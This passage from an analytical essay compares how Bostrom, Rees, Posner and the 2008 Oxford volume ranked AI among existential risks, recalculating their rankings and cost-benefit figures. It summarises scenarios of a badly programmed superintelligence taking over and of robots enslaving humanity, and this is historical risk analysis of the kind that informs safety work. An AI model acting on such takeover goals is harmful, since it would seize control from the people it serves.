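Flawed superintelligence comes second and gets one sentence of 22 words. The machine is badly programmed, as in the bang, and it takes over and carries out its faulty goals, but some kind of posthuman world exists afterwards. Bostrom didn't say which of the two outcomes he thought more likely.

The third shriek is a repressive world government. Bostrom first described one founded on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, with no AI involved. He then added that a small group could form such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. In this case the superintelligence may be programmed perfectly, and the danger comes from what the group wants it to do.

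The upload entry has 247 words and the world government entry has 112. Adding the flawed superintelligence and the original bang brings the total for superintelligence to 470 words, more than any single bang gets but fewer than the 597 in the two nanotechnology entries combined. A stricter count, without the upload and the religious version of the world government, comes to 183.

Bostrom wrote that the shrieks "appear to have substantial probability" and that strategic planning should take them seriously. He meant the class as a whole, including the possibility of something unforeseen, rather than flawed superintelligence by itself.

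### AI's place across all four classes

The other two classes add little about AI.

| Class | Named scenarios, in Bostrom's order | His view of their probability |
|---|---|---|
| Crunches | Resource depletion or ecological destruction; a world government or other static society that stops progress; "dysgenic" pressures; technological arrest | Much smaller than for bangs |
| Shrieks | Transcending upload; flawed superintelligence; repressive world government | "Substantial" |
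| Whimpers | Evolutionary loss of what people value; conquest by extraterrestrials | "Significant", though meeting aliens soon is very unlikely |

Superintelligence appears among the crunches only in a footnote, where Bostrom doubted that a machine that held humanity back for ever would belong there. (The footnote actually says "whimper", presumably by mistake.)

Bostrom said later in the paper that he had ordered the scenarios within each of the four classes roughly by how probable he thought they were. He never merged the classes into one list. Merging them would raise superintelligence's standing, because its danger falls into two classes, while engineered pathogens, grey goo and asteroids appear only among the bangs. The size of the effect depends on probabilities he didn't give. The following figures are invented, but they respect his order.

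| Hazard | As a bang | As a shriek | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, deliberate and accidental | 5% + 2% | | 7% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | | 4% |
| Simulation shutdown | 3.5% | | 3.5% |
| Badly programmed superintelligence | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Engineered pathogen | 2.5% | | 2.5% |

Adding the flawed-superintelligence shriek at 2% raises superintelligence's total from 3% to 5% and moves it from fourth place to second. Including the upload scenario at 2.5% raises the total to 7.5% and puts superintelligence first. But if the flawed-superintelligence shriek had a probability of only 0.2%, the total without the upload would be 3.2%, and superintelligence would stay fourth.

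Nuclear war could also move up a little if crunches are counted, because survivors might be unable to rebuild civilisation after earlier generations had used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals. The evolutionary whimper, which Bostrom wanted long-term strategists to treat as a "weighty concern", might belong above superintelligence. Superintelligence could therefore rank anywhere from first to about fifth in the whole catalogue, so its fourth place among the bangs is a cautious summary of where Bostrom put it.

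### An overall estimate of at least 25%

Bostrom gave only a lower limit for the total risk. He thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and said the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and gave no time frame, although the paper's next paragraph discusses risks over "a couple of centuries or less". His figure is not directly comparable with Leslie's 30%, which covered only extinction, over five centuries.

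Bostrom did not divide the 25% among the hazards or the four classes, so it gives no figure for AI, but his ranking does set upper limits. He ranks three other bangs as at least as probable as badly programmed superintelligence, which can therefore account for at most a quarter of the probability of all bangs. If the total were exactly 25% and consisted entirely of bangs, the probability of extinction by superintelligence would be at most 6.25%. Flawed superintelligence is second among the shrieks, so it can account for at most half of that class, or 12.5% if the whole 25% consisted of shrieks. A higher total would raise both limits, and they are no more reliable than the rough order they come from. The ranking gives no useful minimum.

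Bostrom also gave a reason to distrust intuitions about AI. He suspected a "good-story bias" that leads people to overrate the disasters that make good films. His example was human heroes fighting off "monsters or robot warriors". He said that sudden extinction with no survivors might be much more probable, though nobody would enjoy watching it. In a footnote he called the chance of extermination in a conventional war with robots of roughly human ability "extremely small". His own AI scenarios involve no battles, because a superintelligence would be too far ahead for anyone to fight it. But a machine that consumes the solar system is also a dramatic idea, and Bostrom didn't discuss whether the same bias might have led him to rank it higher.

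### Recommendations for nearly everything except AI

Bostrom ended the paper with proposals, some of which apply to every hazard. For example, he called for more research, complaining that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks, and for an international framework for sharing the costs of prevention. His more specific proposals are spread very unevenly across the hazards.

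| Hazard | What Bostrom proposed |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Temporary limits on its use, with thorough monitoring; defences before weapons; force against states that refuse to cooperate, as a last resort; eventually an international security system |
| Pandemics, natural or engineered | Vaccines and drugs, disease monitoring, stockpiles of antidotes, quarantine rehearsals; delaying biological weapons |
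| Physics disasters | A public watchdog able to commission reviews of hazardous experiments in advance |
| Asteroids | More funding for mapping |
| Nuclear war | Nothing beyond the existing literature |
| Superintelligence | Develop it early |

Bostrom gave nanotechnology by far the most attention. He considered a case in which a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects to atomic precision, and designs for destructive machines that copy themselves are already on the internet. Other laboratories will soon catch up, and there is no reliable defence. He concluded that responsible states should first try persuasion and pressure, but that a pre-emptive attack on a country that refused regulation could be justified, even if that country had not yet used violence. He described no comparable case for a country about to build an unsafe superintelligence,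 although much of the reasoning seems to apply there too.

His advice on superintelligence came from a principle he called differential technological development. Joy had wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies, but Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop any feasible technology with large commercial potential. He believed people could still influence the order in which technologies arrived, by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He counted superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting" because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and adequate defences. He thought developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that people might prefer to reach superintelligence through uploading,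 which nanotechnology would make much easier.

Yudkowsky had made almost the same comparison in 2001. He argued that safe AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI, so Friendly AI was the best challenge to take on first.

The weak point in Bostrom's case is his remark that the dangers of superintelligence are ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what". Even if that is true, the size of the dangers may depend on when people face them. If researchers needed another thirty years to learn how to specify a machine's goals safely, getting superintelligence early would mean getting it before they knew how. Yudkowsky argued, on the other hand, that more powerful computers reduce the skill needed to build an AI without making it easier to work out how to make one Friendly, so a long delay could put the technology within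 reach of less capable people. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly safety research would advance in the meantime, and in 2002 there was hardly any. Bostrom's call for more work on existential risks in general would have covered such research, but he proposed no programme to start it, although he did propose specific measures for asteroids and particle accelerators, both of which he had ranked well below superintelligence.

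## Martin Rees's 2003 book

In *Our Final Hour*, published a year after Bostrom's paper, Martin Rees gave superintelligent machines much less prominence than Bostrom had. He put the odds of civilisation surviving the century at no better than even, but he worried most about how much damage one person might soon be able to do with an engineered virus.

Rees was Britain's Astronomer Royal, an honorary post for a leading astronomer. In *Our Fragile Future*, a Vision interview about the book, he said he was not an expert in many of the relevant sciences and had tried to quote people who were. His treatment of AI therefore depends a good deal on which experts he trusted.

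### The chapters

Rees divided the book into a prologue, twelve chapters and an epilogue. The page counts below are for the American edition.

| Chapter | Pages | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Prologue | 8 | Overview of the hazards |
| Technology Shock | 16 | Future technology, including changes to human beings and superintelligent machines |
| The Doomsday Clock | 16 | Nuclear war |
| Post-2000 Threats: Terror and Error | 20 | Attacks and accidents, above all biological ones |
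| Perpetrators and Palliatives | 12 | Who might cause a disaster, and what might help |
| Slowing Science Down? | 16 | Restraints on research |
| Baseline Natural Hazards | 10 | Asteroid impacts |
| Human Threats to Earth | 16 | Environmental damage |
| Extreme Risks: A Pascalian Wager | 20 | Accelerator experiments |
| The Doomsday Philosophers | 6 | The doomsday argument |
| Three chapters on science and the cosmos, and the epilogue | 48 | The future of science, life and space travel |

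Nuclear war, asteroids, environmental damage and accelerator experiments each have a chapter mostly to themselves. Biological disasters take up the largest part of a long chapter and continue into the next. Neither nanotechnology nor superintelligence has its own chapter.

Rees did bring up superintelligent machines early, though, writing at the start of "Technology Shock" that such a machine "could be the last invention humans ever make". The sentence before it is about science altering human beings themselves, so the 16-page chapter covers at least one other large subject. Even the whole chapter is shorter than the discussion of accelerator accidents, which Rees thought might be "exceedingly unlikely". As in Bostrom's paper, a physics disaster took a lot of explaining, however improbable it was.

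Descriptions of the book differ on whether AI was one of its subjects. *End of the world?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, described its primary focus as engineered pathogens, runaway nanomachines and superintelligent computers, and reported that Rees thought grey goo a remote possibility. But Grayling, in *Apocalypse Now*, summed up the threats as nuclear, biological and environmental. The 2004 blurb for Rees's *Our Final Century* mentions asteroids, disease, nanobots and the Large Hadron Collider, but not AI. These descriptions are all short, but even a short one would have had to include the biological threat to be fair to the book.

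### What machines might do, and who said so

The prologue has the clearest statement of AI's place among the newer hazards. In one sentence, Rees listed engineered airborne viruses, which "could" wipe out populations, then drugs that may change human character, then the possibility that "we may even one day be threatened" by self-copying nanomachines or superintelligent computers. The wording becomes more tentative with each hazard, and the computers come last.

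In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, his newspaper article about the book, Rees used almost the same sentence but stopped after the drugs. The article was short, so he had to leave something out. He kept the viruses, the bomb and the lone fanatic, and cut the nanomachines, the computers and the accelerator accident. Since the computers weren't the only hazard he cut, the omission doesn't show any particular doubt about AI, but it does suggest that he thought his argument could do without all three.

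Rees gave no date for superintelligence in these passages, only "one day". By contrast, he thought that within perhaps a decade some individuals would be able to cause events as bad as the worst terrorist attacks of the time.

Rees said more about what the machines might do in a June 2004 lecture, *Science in a Complex World*. He described a conjecture that technical change might speed up towards a "singularity", with computers taking over scientific discovery and the design of their successors. This is the intelligence explosion under another name, but Rees left out the part that made it dangerous in Bostrom's account. He didn't discuss what goals the machines would have or why they might harm anyone.

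He also called the people behind the idea "rather flaky futurologists", usually found in California, and said the singularity was "probably science fiction", although nobody could be absolutely sure. The book seems to have been similarly sceptical. A note on the website Fourmilab (2003) complains that Rees labelled nearly everyone he named according to whether he approved of them, and that he called Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had answered Joy, a "guru". The writer was plainly irritated, so he or she may have exaggerated, but the label fits with what Rees said a year later.

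Rees had reason to distrust forecasts from enthusiasts, but he also thought that forecasts of technology were generally poor. He told his 2004 audience about a 1920s magazine that showed the aeroplanes of the future with wings stacked like Venetian blinds, and about the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissing nuclear energy as "moonshine". The magazine extended a trend that soon stopped, while Rutherford made the opposite mistake and ruled out something that happened within his colleagues' lifetimes. Rees concluded from such cases that people should keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas on the fringes of science fiction, and he kept using the phrase for years.

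### Even odds for civilisation

Rees wrote in the prologue that the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty" that present civilisation would survive to the end of the century. People often turn this into a prediction about extinction. Yetman (November 2026), for example, presented it in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving* as even odds that "we'd survive the century".

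Rees told Vision that he saw a 50% chance of a setback to civilisation as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that it was unlikely everyone would die. His figure is higher than Leslie's 30% or Bostrom's minimum of 25%, but it covers a much milder outcome. A war that killed a billion people and wrecked most large cities would count towards Rees's 50%, but not towards the other two figures if humanity later recovered.

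Rees's choice of outcome probably lowers AI's standing. He counted cases in which a pathogen or a nuclear exchange does terrible damage but leaves most people alive, whereas the superintelligence in Bostrom's example either stays under control or kills everyone, with little in between.

Rees didn't divide the 50% among the hazards, but his remarks make it fairly clear which ones account for most of it. In the 2004 lecture he treated nuclear weapons as a baseline risk for the coming century, because a new superpower stand-off might go less well than the last. He also observed in the book that a threat that looks modest in any one year adds up over decades. A steady risk of 0.7% a year comes to about 50% over a century, so reaching even odds doesn't require anything as exotic as a superintelligence.

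Beyond this baseline, Rees thought individuals or small groups with powerful technology would pose a threat that overshadowed nuclear weapons. Suppose a million people have the skill to release a lethal pathogen, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, on purpose or by mistake. The chance of at least one release is then about 63% a year. These numbers are invented, but they show why Rees was so concerned about how many people would have the skill. Deterrence, which works on a few governments that want to survive, doesn't work on a million strangers when one of them may be suicidal or careless.

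Turney (2003), reviewing the book for the *Independent* in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, also found that "bio-error or bio-terror" alarmed Rees most, and mentioned Rees's $1,000 bet that engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020. Turney listed superintelligent robots among the book's threats but thought engineered viruses were much closer to reality than the other dangers.

A superintelligence fits poorly into this scheme. Rees was thinking about people who misuse a tool or lose control of it, but a machine that pursues its own goals is not a tool in that sense. He could have put it under "error", since badly specified goals are a programmer's mistake. The prologue mentions a "devastating software error" as a possible accident, in the same sentence as an escaped pathogen. But such an error is closer to the breakdown of information systems that Leslie worried about than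 to a machine that outwits its makers.

Rees even counted computers among his reasons for hope. He told Vision that miniaturisation and information technology, the fastest-developing technologies, were benign because they could improve people's lives without using more raw materials. Bostrom had also thought that superintelligence could do a great deal of good, but he was talking about the same machine that might kill everyone. Rees had ordinary computers in mind, and he could welcome them without taking a view on superintelligence.

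### Precaution for accelerators and pathogens

Turney found few solutions in the book beyond narrowing the gap between rich and poor and accepting the kind of surveillance associated with police states. Both measures address dangerous individuals and would do little about a badly programmed machine in a well-run laboratory.

In the lecture, Rees called for caution about experiments that create conditions with no precedent in nature or that might release a dangerous pathogen. He argued that even a small probability of a global disaster is unacceptable. He rejected Joy's proposal to give up the most dangerous research, because most discoveries can be used for both good and bad ends, and he feared that international rules would be as hard to enforce as drug laws. He mentioned computers taking over as one of Joy's worries and said it still seemed "rather like science fiction".

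Rees's treatment of AI is somewhat at odds with his own principle, which did not require him to think superintelligence likely before recommending precautions. He thought an accelerator disaster exceedingly unlikely and still wanted somebody to consider carefully whether the experiments should go ahead. His best defence is that an accelerator experiment has a date, a budget and a committee that can refuse permission, whereas nobody in 2004 could have pointed to a comparable experiment in AI. This explains why he proposed no restriction, but not why he proposed no research, which would have cost very little.

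### The 2008 foreword

Five years after the book, Rees had another chance to rank the hazards in his foreword to the volume edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. The foreword is short enough that its words can be counted.

| Hazard | Words, roughly | When |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 370 | Already under way; the worst effects a century or more ahead |
| Nuclear weapons | 300 | Already possible |
| Biological and cyber threats from individuals | 260 | Within ten to twenty years |
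| Loss of species | 160 | Already under way |
| Superintelligence | 40 | No date |

Rees gave superintelligence three sentences. He asked "what about Artificial Intelligence?", repeated the remark about the last invention, and again advised readers to keep their minds open, or at least ajar. The passage comes after he turns to the later decades of the century and to the possibility, which he thought might be only centuries away, that our descendants might no longer be distinctively human.

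In the book, Rees wrote that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention humans ever make, which might mean that they die. In the foreword, he changed this slightly to the last invention they "need ever make", which sounds more as if they would no longer have to invent anything. The second version is closer to the original by the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Rees left out this proviso, which was the only part of Good's sentence about danger.

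Although AI seems less prominent in the foreword, the other speculative technologies fared worse. The foreword omits grey goo, mentions nanotechnology only as a source of economic growth, and gives a single phrase to physics, which had 20 pages in the book. Rees wrote that he used to think such distant possibilities irrelevant to practical policy but no longer did. Of the three hazards he had cut from his 2003 article, he now named only superintelligence as something readers should think about.

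### Rees on AI after 2008

Rees became much more interested in AI over the next decade, and in 2012 he helped found a centre at Cambridge to study existential risk. He did not immediately accept that AI was the main danger, and in 2013 he still called progress in machine intelligence patchy. In a talk published in the New Statesman (2014), he looked back on the book and again expected devastating setbacks rather than the end of humanity.

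The change is clearer in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (Rees, 2015), where Rees wrote that concern about the downsides of advanced AI was rising on the agenda, "and rightly". He reported that many people, himself included, thought the field already needed guidelines for responsible innovation, as synthetic biology did. This was a modest proposal, but in 2003 and 2004 he had offered none specific to AI. He described the remaining disagreement as one about speed rather than direction, with the more cautious expecting the changes to take centuries rather than decades. He now treated those who expected machines to overtake humans as one side of a respectable debate, no longer as flaky Californians.

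The introduction to another of Rees's articles from that year, *How soon will robots take over the world?*, describes an explosion in AI sending people "hurtling towards a post-human future", though an editor may well have written that line. In the article itself, Rees warned, much as he had in 2004, that scientists are "rotten forecasters", often worse than science-fiction writers.

His priorities changed less than his tone. In December 2015, Rees began *A Christmas message from Martin Rees* (Rees, 2015) with the networks that modern life depends on, such as electricity grids, air traffic control and international finance. He wrote that their failure would paralyse cities and empty supermarket shelves within days. He then turned to how fast air travel can spread a pandemic. AI came after both, and he noted how clumsy robots still were. The order of topics in a magazine article is weak evidence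 of a ranking, but the 2008 foreword also put threats from biology and computer networks before thinking machines.

By 2018, AI had its own section in Rees's *On the Future*, alongside sections on nuclear threats and biotechnology. In a speech from this period, which Highfield reproduces in *Robots in 2050 and Beyond*, Rees again asked his audience to keep their minds open, or at least ajar. In 2004 he had illustrated the same advice with futurologists he didn't trust. This time he used better evidence, a program from the London company DeepMind that had beaten a champion at the board game Go.

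Rees later came to take AI far more seriously, but he still thought mainly about disasters that leave survivors. In *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, an Undark interview fifteen years after the book, he called human extinction "most unlikely" but said that people would be lucky to get through the century without major setbacks to civilisation.

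## Richard Posner's 2004 book and its cost-benefit method

In *Catastrophe*, Richard Posner spent about two pages on superintelligent robots and then left them out of his cost-benefit analysis. Unlike Rees, he tried to put hazards on a common scale, using dollars, so readers can check whether he left AI out because the figures didn't justify including it or because he never calculated them.

### One hazard from each group

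Posner sorted catastrophes into natural disasters, scientific accidents, unintended side effects of other human activity, and deliberate attacks (p. 21, cited in Stone's 2005 note *Anti-Prognostication*, University of Miami Law Review). He chose one risk from each group, in that order, for full analysis: asteroid impacts, a strangelet accident, climate change and bioterrorism. He placed superintelligent robots among the scientific accidents, alongside grey goo, genetically modified organisms and the strangelet.

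As Parson describes it, Posner dropped earthquakes, volcanoes, natural pandemics and species loss because he thought they were too small to count as true catastrophes. He dropped self-copying nanomachines and superintelligent machines because it would take "decades of scientific advance" to make them real threats. He also dropped comets as improbable, since only about 1% as many comets as asteroids come dangerously close to the Earth (p. 24). Posner argued that below some cut-off in probability, a threat would take up more attention than it was worth (pp. 182–183).

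These reasons don't hold equally well over time. An earthquake will be no more able to end civilisation in 2050 than in 2004, but a hazard that is decades away gets closer every year, so the justification for leaving it out is at best temporary.

### Pages 41 and 42

Posner began his discussion of robots with chess, which he described as a game modelled on war. He reasoned that if computers could beat people at chess, robots "several generations from now may be able to beat any nation in a war" (p. 41). He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because chess has a limited number of moves and no shortage of resources. Stone adds that chess players, unlike generals, can see the whole board. Posner allowed that a robot might one day run a program capable of enslaving or destroying humanity, but thought this would be hard to achieve because the obstacle to matching the human brain was software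 rather than hardware (p. 42).

This case is weaker than the one Bostrom had made two years earlier, which required only a badly chosen goal and no fighting. Posner's robots win a war, which is close to the film plot that Bostrom suspected of distorting people's judgement, and Stone gives no reason why they would start one. Posner had a better comparison in his warning that genetically modified salmon could escape and outcompete native salmon (p. 38), which would require no hostility or war. Stone reports that Posner saw robots and humans in the same way.

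Stone thought Posner overrated the software problem, and cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to match human intelligence in less than fifty years and machines that could reason by 2030 or 2040. Those dates were still decades after 2004, so Stone and Posner disagreed less about the date than Stone's objection suggests. Posner's phrase "several generations" is vaguer, and if he meant human generations, he may have been thinking of the end of the century or later.

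The publisher's description gave robots more prominence than Posner's analysis did. The version at the bookseller Labyrinth Books includes "conquest by superintelligent robots" among the possible extinction events that "warrant serious thought". By contrast, Leslie and Rees had both discussed thinking machines, but their publishers' descriptions did not mention the machines.

Posner gave no probability for a robot takeover. Bostrom noted that Posner also gave no figure for the overall risk of catastrophe, calling it only "significant". Posner's proposals were mostly general ones, such as a special court for scientific cases and a requirement that law students learn some science. These might have helped a little with AI, as with any technical subject, but neither was aimed at it.

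### Putting a price on extinction

The method starts from expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. A 1% chance of losing $100 billion has an expected loss of $1 billion. A precaution that would remove that chance is worth buying if it costs less than $1 billion.

To apply cost-benefit analysis to extinction, Posner needed a price for everyone's life. Economists usually infer the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Someone who pays $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death is valuing life at $7 million ($70 divided by 1/100,000). This rate is for small risks, so it doesn't imply that the person would agree to die for $7 million. Nearly everyone would want far more per unit of risk to play Russian roulette.

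Posner thought $7 million too high for the rarest catastrophes. The figure came from rich countries, and most people are much poorer. Also, the yearly chance of extinction was smaller than any risk in the studies, and he believed that people accept very small risks in return for almost nothing. He therefore cut the value of a life to $50,000 (p. 169) and doubled the world's population as a crude allowance for future generations:

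- 6 billion people × 2 = 12 billion lives
- 12 billion lives × $50,000 = $600 trillion

Parson called this cut Posner's "strangest proposal". Even when the value of life stays the same, people pay less to avoid a smaller risk. At $7 million a life, avoiding a 1 in 10 million chance of death is worth 70 cents, while at $50,000 it is worth half a cent. Parson saw no good evidence for the $50,000 figure, and pointed out that in standard theory the value of life stays constant once the risk falls below about 1 in 1,000. With a conventional value, the loss from extinction would be 40 to 100 times larger. Posner defended his figure as deliberately conservative, so that nobody could accuse him of inflating the danger.

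The allowance for future generations matters even more. Posner cited an estimate that 100 quadrillion people could live before the Sun destroys the Earth (p. 191). Valuing each of their lives at $50,000 would make the loss about eight million times $600 trillion. He didn't accept that calculation, because giving all those people the same weight as the living would leave the present generation with almost nothing.

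Discounting has the opposite effect, because economists count a future dollar as worth less than a present one. At a rate of 5% a year, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years (p. 152). Posner was uneasy about this. In his later chapter for the volume edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, he suggested treating a discount rate as a time limit on concern. A loss of $1 a year for ever, discounted at 4%, is worth $25 today, which is the same as counting the next 25 years in full and ignoring everything afterwards. At 1% the limit is 100 years.

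### Working backwards from what governments spend

Often nobody knows how probable a disaster is, so Posner ran the calculation in reverse. He divided what a government spends each year on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the yearly probability that would justify the spending. In Bostrom and Cirkovic's example, spending $1 million a year to prevent a loss of $1 billion implies a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the real probability looks much higher, the government may be spending too little.

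The editors called this a first stab at the problem. If $1 million is enough for every useful precaution, there is no reason to spend more, however likely the disaster is. Posner made the same point by supposing that a government spends $1 billion to prevent a $100 billion loss, which implies a probability of 1 in 100, when the true probability is 1 in 10. The expected loss is then $10 billion. But the first $1 billion of spending might reduce that to $500 million, and spending another $1 billion to remove the rest would be foolish.

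Parson worked out that the shortcut gives exactly the right level of spending only if doubling the spending always halves the probability. If extra money reduces the probability by less than that, the government should spend less than the rule suggests, and if nothing can reduce the risk, it should spend nothing.

| Hazard | Yearly spending | Loss | Implied yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people | $3.9 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 770 million |
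| Biological attack that kills 100 million Americans | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 |
| Abrupt climate change (loss to the United States) | $1.7 billion | $67 trillion | 1 in 39,000 |

The asteroid result is the most convincing because astronomers have an independent estimate to compare it with. A British task force put the yearly chance of such an impact at 1 in 250,000, about 3,000 times the implied figure. For bioterrorism, Posner could say only that 1 in 500,000 seemed too low. The book gives the climate figure as 1 in 388,000, but Parson traced that number to an arithmetic error.

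The shortcut does not work for a hazard that everyone ignores. Posner believed that nobody was spending anything to prevent a strangelet accident, which implies a probability of zero however dangerous accelerators may be. The same would be true of AI. Even spending $1 million a year, set against a loss of $600 trillion, implies a chance of only 1 in 600 million, a figure that reflects the size of the budget more than the danger from AI.

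### The strangelet calculation

To assess the strangelet risk, Posner did a full cost-benefit analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory that began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. He assumed that it would run for ten years, used a discount rate of 3%, and put the probability of a disaster at 1 in 10 million a year. Multiplying that probability by $600 trillion gives an expected loss of $60 million a year. Stone sets out the figures from pages 140 to 142 of the book.

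| | Per year | Ten-year total, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | | $0.6 billion |
| Running costs | $130 million | $1.1 billion |
| Expected loss from extinction | $60 million | $0.5 billion |
| **All costs** | | **$2.2 billion** |
| **Benefits** | $250 million | **$2.1 billion** |

Posner calculated that the collider would be worth $400 million more than it costs if it posed no risk of extinction. Including that risk made its costs exceed its benefits by $100 million, so he concluded that Brookhaven should close it, at least for a time.

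The collider fails Posner's test only narrowly. Before rounding, it breaks even at a yearly risk of about 1 in 12 million, and Posner assumed 1 in 10 million, a point between the figures of two groups of physicists. One group's upper limit works out at about 1 in 500 million a year, which would reduce the expected loss over ten years from $500 million to $10 million. The other's was about 1 in 5 million, which would raise the loss to $1 billion. Posner also called his $250 million figure for the benefits a "wild guess" and suspected that the true value to society was lower.

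A writer for The Harvard Crimson asked the university's experimental particle physicists whether Posner's calculations were on target and reported that they unanimously said no. The physicists may well have been right about the probability, but the result depends as much on the dollar value assigned to a life. At a conventional value, even a risk of 1 in 500 million would eliminate most or all of the collider's $400 million surplus.

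### The same arithmetic applied to AI

Suppose, for comparison, that the yearly chance of extinction by a superintelligent machine is also 1 in 10 million, the figure assumed for the strangelet. The calculation doesn't depend on the cause of the disaster, and the loss is again $600 trillion because everyone dies in both cases. The expected loss is therefore also the same, at $60 million a year, or $500 million over ten years.

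Timing matters, because a superintelligence could not have killed anyone in 2004. If the danger is zero for fifty years and then 1 in 10 million a year for the next ten, the expected loss falls from $500 million to about $117 million when discounted at 3%, or about $40 million at 5%. Even the lower figure is more than the roughly $30 million that NASA's asteroid tracking would cost over ten years at $3.9 million a year, and Posner thought that budget far too small.

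AI ranks higher still if the risk is added up over a century, which Posner recommended in his 2008 chapter as another way to take the future seriously. He calculated that a 10-kilometre asteroid with a 1 in 75 million chance of hitting the Earth each year has about a 1 in 750,000 chance of doing so within a hundred years. He thought this might justify spending several hundred million dollars, perhaps several billion. If AI is harmless for fifty years and then carries an extinction risk of 1 in 10 million a year for the next fifty, its chance of causing extinction within the century is 1 in 200,000, nearly four times the chance of the asteroid hitting.

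So the cost-benefit method did not exclude AI. Posner excluded it earlier, when he screened out hazards that needed decades of further science.

But the method would not have supported closing down AI research. Closing the collider would have meant losing some knowledge of the early universe, which Posner valued at no more than $250 million a year. The benefits of AI research were surely much larger than an expected loss of $60 million a year, even to Posner, who called turning people into "near-gods" a dubious gain (the passage is reproduced on the page *Richard Posner*). A small research programme to reduce the risk would have been easier to justify. If it could remove a tenth of the expected loss, it would be worth up to $6 million a year.

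All of this depends on the assumed probability. A 1% chance of AI causing extinction over a century would mean a yearly risk about a thousand times higher, and the expected loss would rise to $60 billion a year even at $50,000 a life. Two groups of physicists gave Posner a range of probabilities for the strangelet, but he had nothing comparable for AI.

### Parson's and McCluskey's complaints

Posner can't have left AI out only because he lacked numbers, since he analysed other hazards without them. He held that nobody could put any probability on abrupt global warming, yet he argued at length for a heavy tax on emissions.

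Parson saw this as an example of the book's main fault, which was that Posner promised a common framework for all catastrophic risks and then applied it unevenly. It worked well for asteroids. For the strangelet, Parson thought the result depended on numbers that anyone could reasonably change, while the real choice was how much risk a society should accept in pursuit of knowledge. The case for an emissions tax came from a separate argument about how energy markets respond to prices. On bioterrorism, where the main precautions would restrict scientific freedom and civil liberties, Posner abandoned the framework and relied on his view that defenders of those liberties exaggerated the harm. Parson agreed that all four hazards deserved more attention, but judged the framework "so rough as to be nearly useless".

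Posner was also inconsistent about how severe a catastrophe had to be. His climate disaster was a permanent 20% loss of income, and Parson wondered how anything so mild had passed the first screening. Machines enslaving or destroying humanity would plainly be worse, so AI met the test of size more easily than climate change, one of the four hazards that Posner kept.

There are signs that Posner had not looked very carefully into when dangerous technologies might arrive. Peter McCluskey, an investor who reviewed the book on his blog in January 2005, noticed that page 117 said engineers had already built primitive nanotechnology assemblers. McCluskey thought this was false and found nothing earlier in the book to support it. If Posner believed it, it is odd that he treated dangerous nanomachines as safely remote.

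McCluskey thought Posner had argued very well that people do too little about improbable disasters, and praised his summary of the risks as thorough. But he was disappointed that Posner "gave little attention to the risks of AI". He guessed that a specialist in law and economics had little to offer on what was "more of an engineering problem", and one that better laws were unlikely to solve.

The guess is plausible but incomplete, because Posner readily discussed asteroid deflection, which is also an engineering problem. As with Rees, it probably mattered more that AI, unlike asteroid tracking or accelerators, had no public project to fund or stop, so a judge looking for policies to evaluate had few to consider. This fits Parson's account, since a technology decades away usually has no budget line.

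### The 2008 chapter

Posner did not mention AI in his later chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic. He wrote about tsunamis, the flooding of New Orleans, asteroids, bioterrorism and the Brookhaven collider, and gave more than half of the chapter to global warming.

Some of what Posner wrote about global warming is still relevant to AI. He argued that if the disastrous effects were certain to be at least fifty years away, it would make sense to avoid heavy costs now and wait for science to find a cheap solution. This is the closest he came to giving a reason to screen hazards by date. But he was arguing against heavy costs, so his argument would not have ruled out early research on AI, which would have been cheap.

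He also explained why spending early can be worthwhile even when the danger may turn out to be imaginary. In his example, a country has a 70% chance of having to spend $500 billion ten years from now to prevent a climate disaster. Spending $100 billion today on developing new technology would halve that later cost. At a 3% discount rate, the saving is worth about $130 billion today, allowing for the 30% chance that the country won't need the technology. Posner compared this to buying an option, which the buyer can leave unused if the problem goes away.

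Early work on how to give machines safe goals might have been an option of this kind. Posner's argument does not transfer perfectly, because he thought waiting would probably have been right for the climate too if greenhouse gases did not build up almost irreversibly in the atmosphere, and nothing comparable was building up in AI in 2008. But if the research was slow, a late start could have been as hard to make up for as a buildup of gases.

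## The 2008 Oxford volume and the poll of conference participants

Posner's 2008 chapter appeared in the same book as the longest discussion of AI in any of the five catalogues. Bostrom and Cirkovic edited the book, which Oxford University Press published on 3 July 2008. Two weeks later, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a conference on the same subject and polled the participants. The poll gave a separate probability for AI, which the earlier catalogues had not done. The median answer was a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity before 2100, tied for the highest among eight hazards. But participants thought AI was less likely than nearly all the other hazards to kill a million people.

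### Thirty-eight pages on AI

The table lists the book's chapters on particular hazards, longest first. The lengths include reference lists.

| Subject of chapter | Pages | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear terrorism | 402–449 | 48 |
| Artificial intelligence | 308–345 | 38 |
| Biotechnology | 450–480 | 31 |
| Supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and cosmic rays | 238–262 | 25 |
| Nanotechnology | 481–503 | 23 |
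| Climate change | 265–286 | 22 |
| Nuclear war | 381–401 | 21 |
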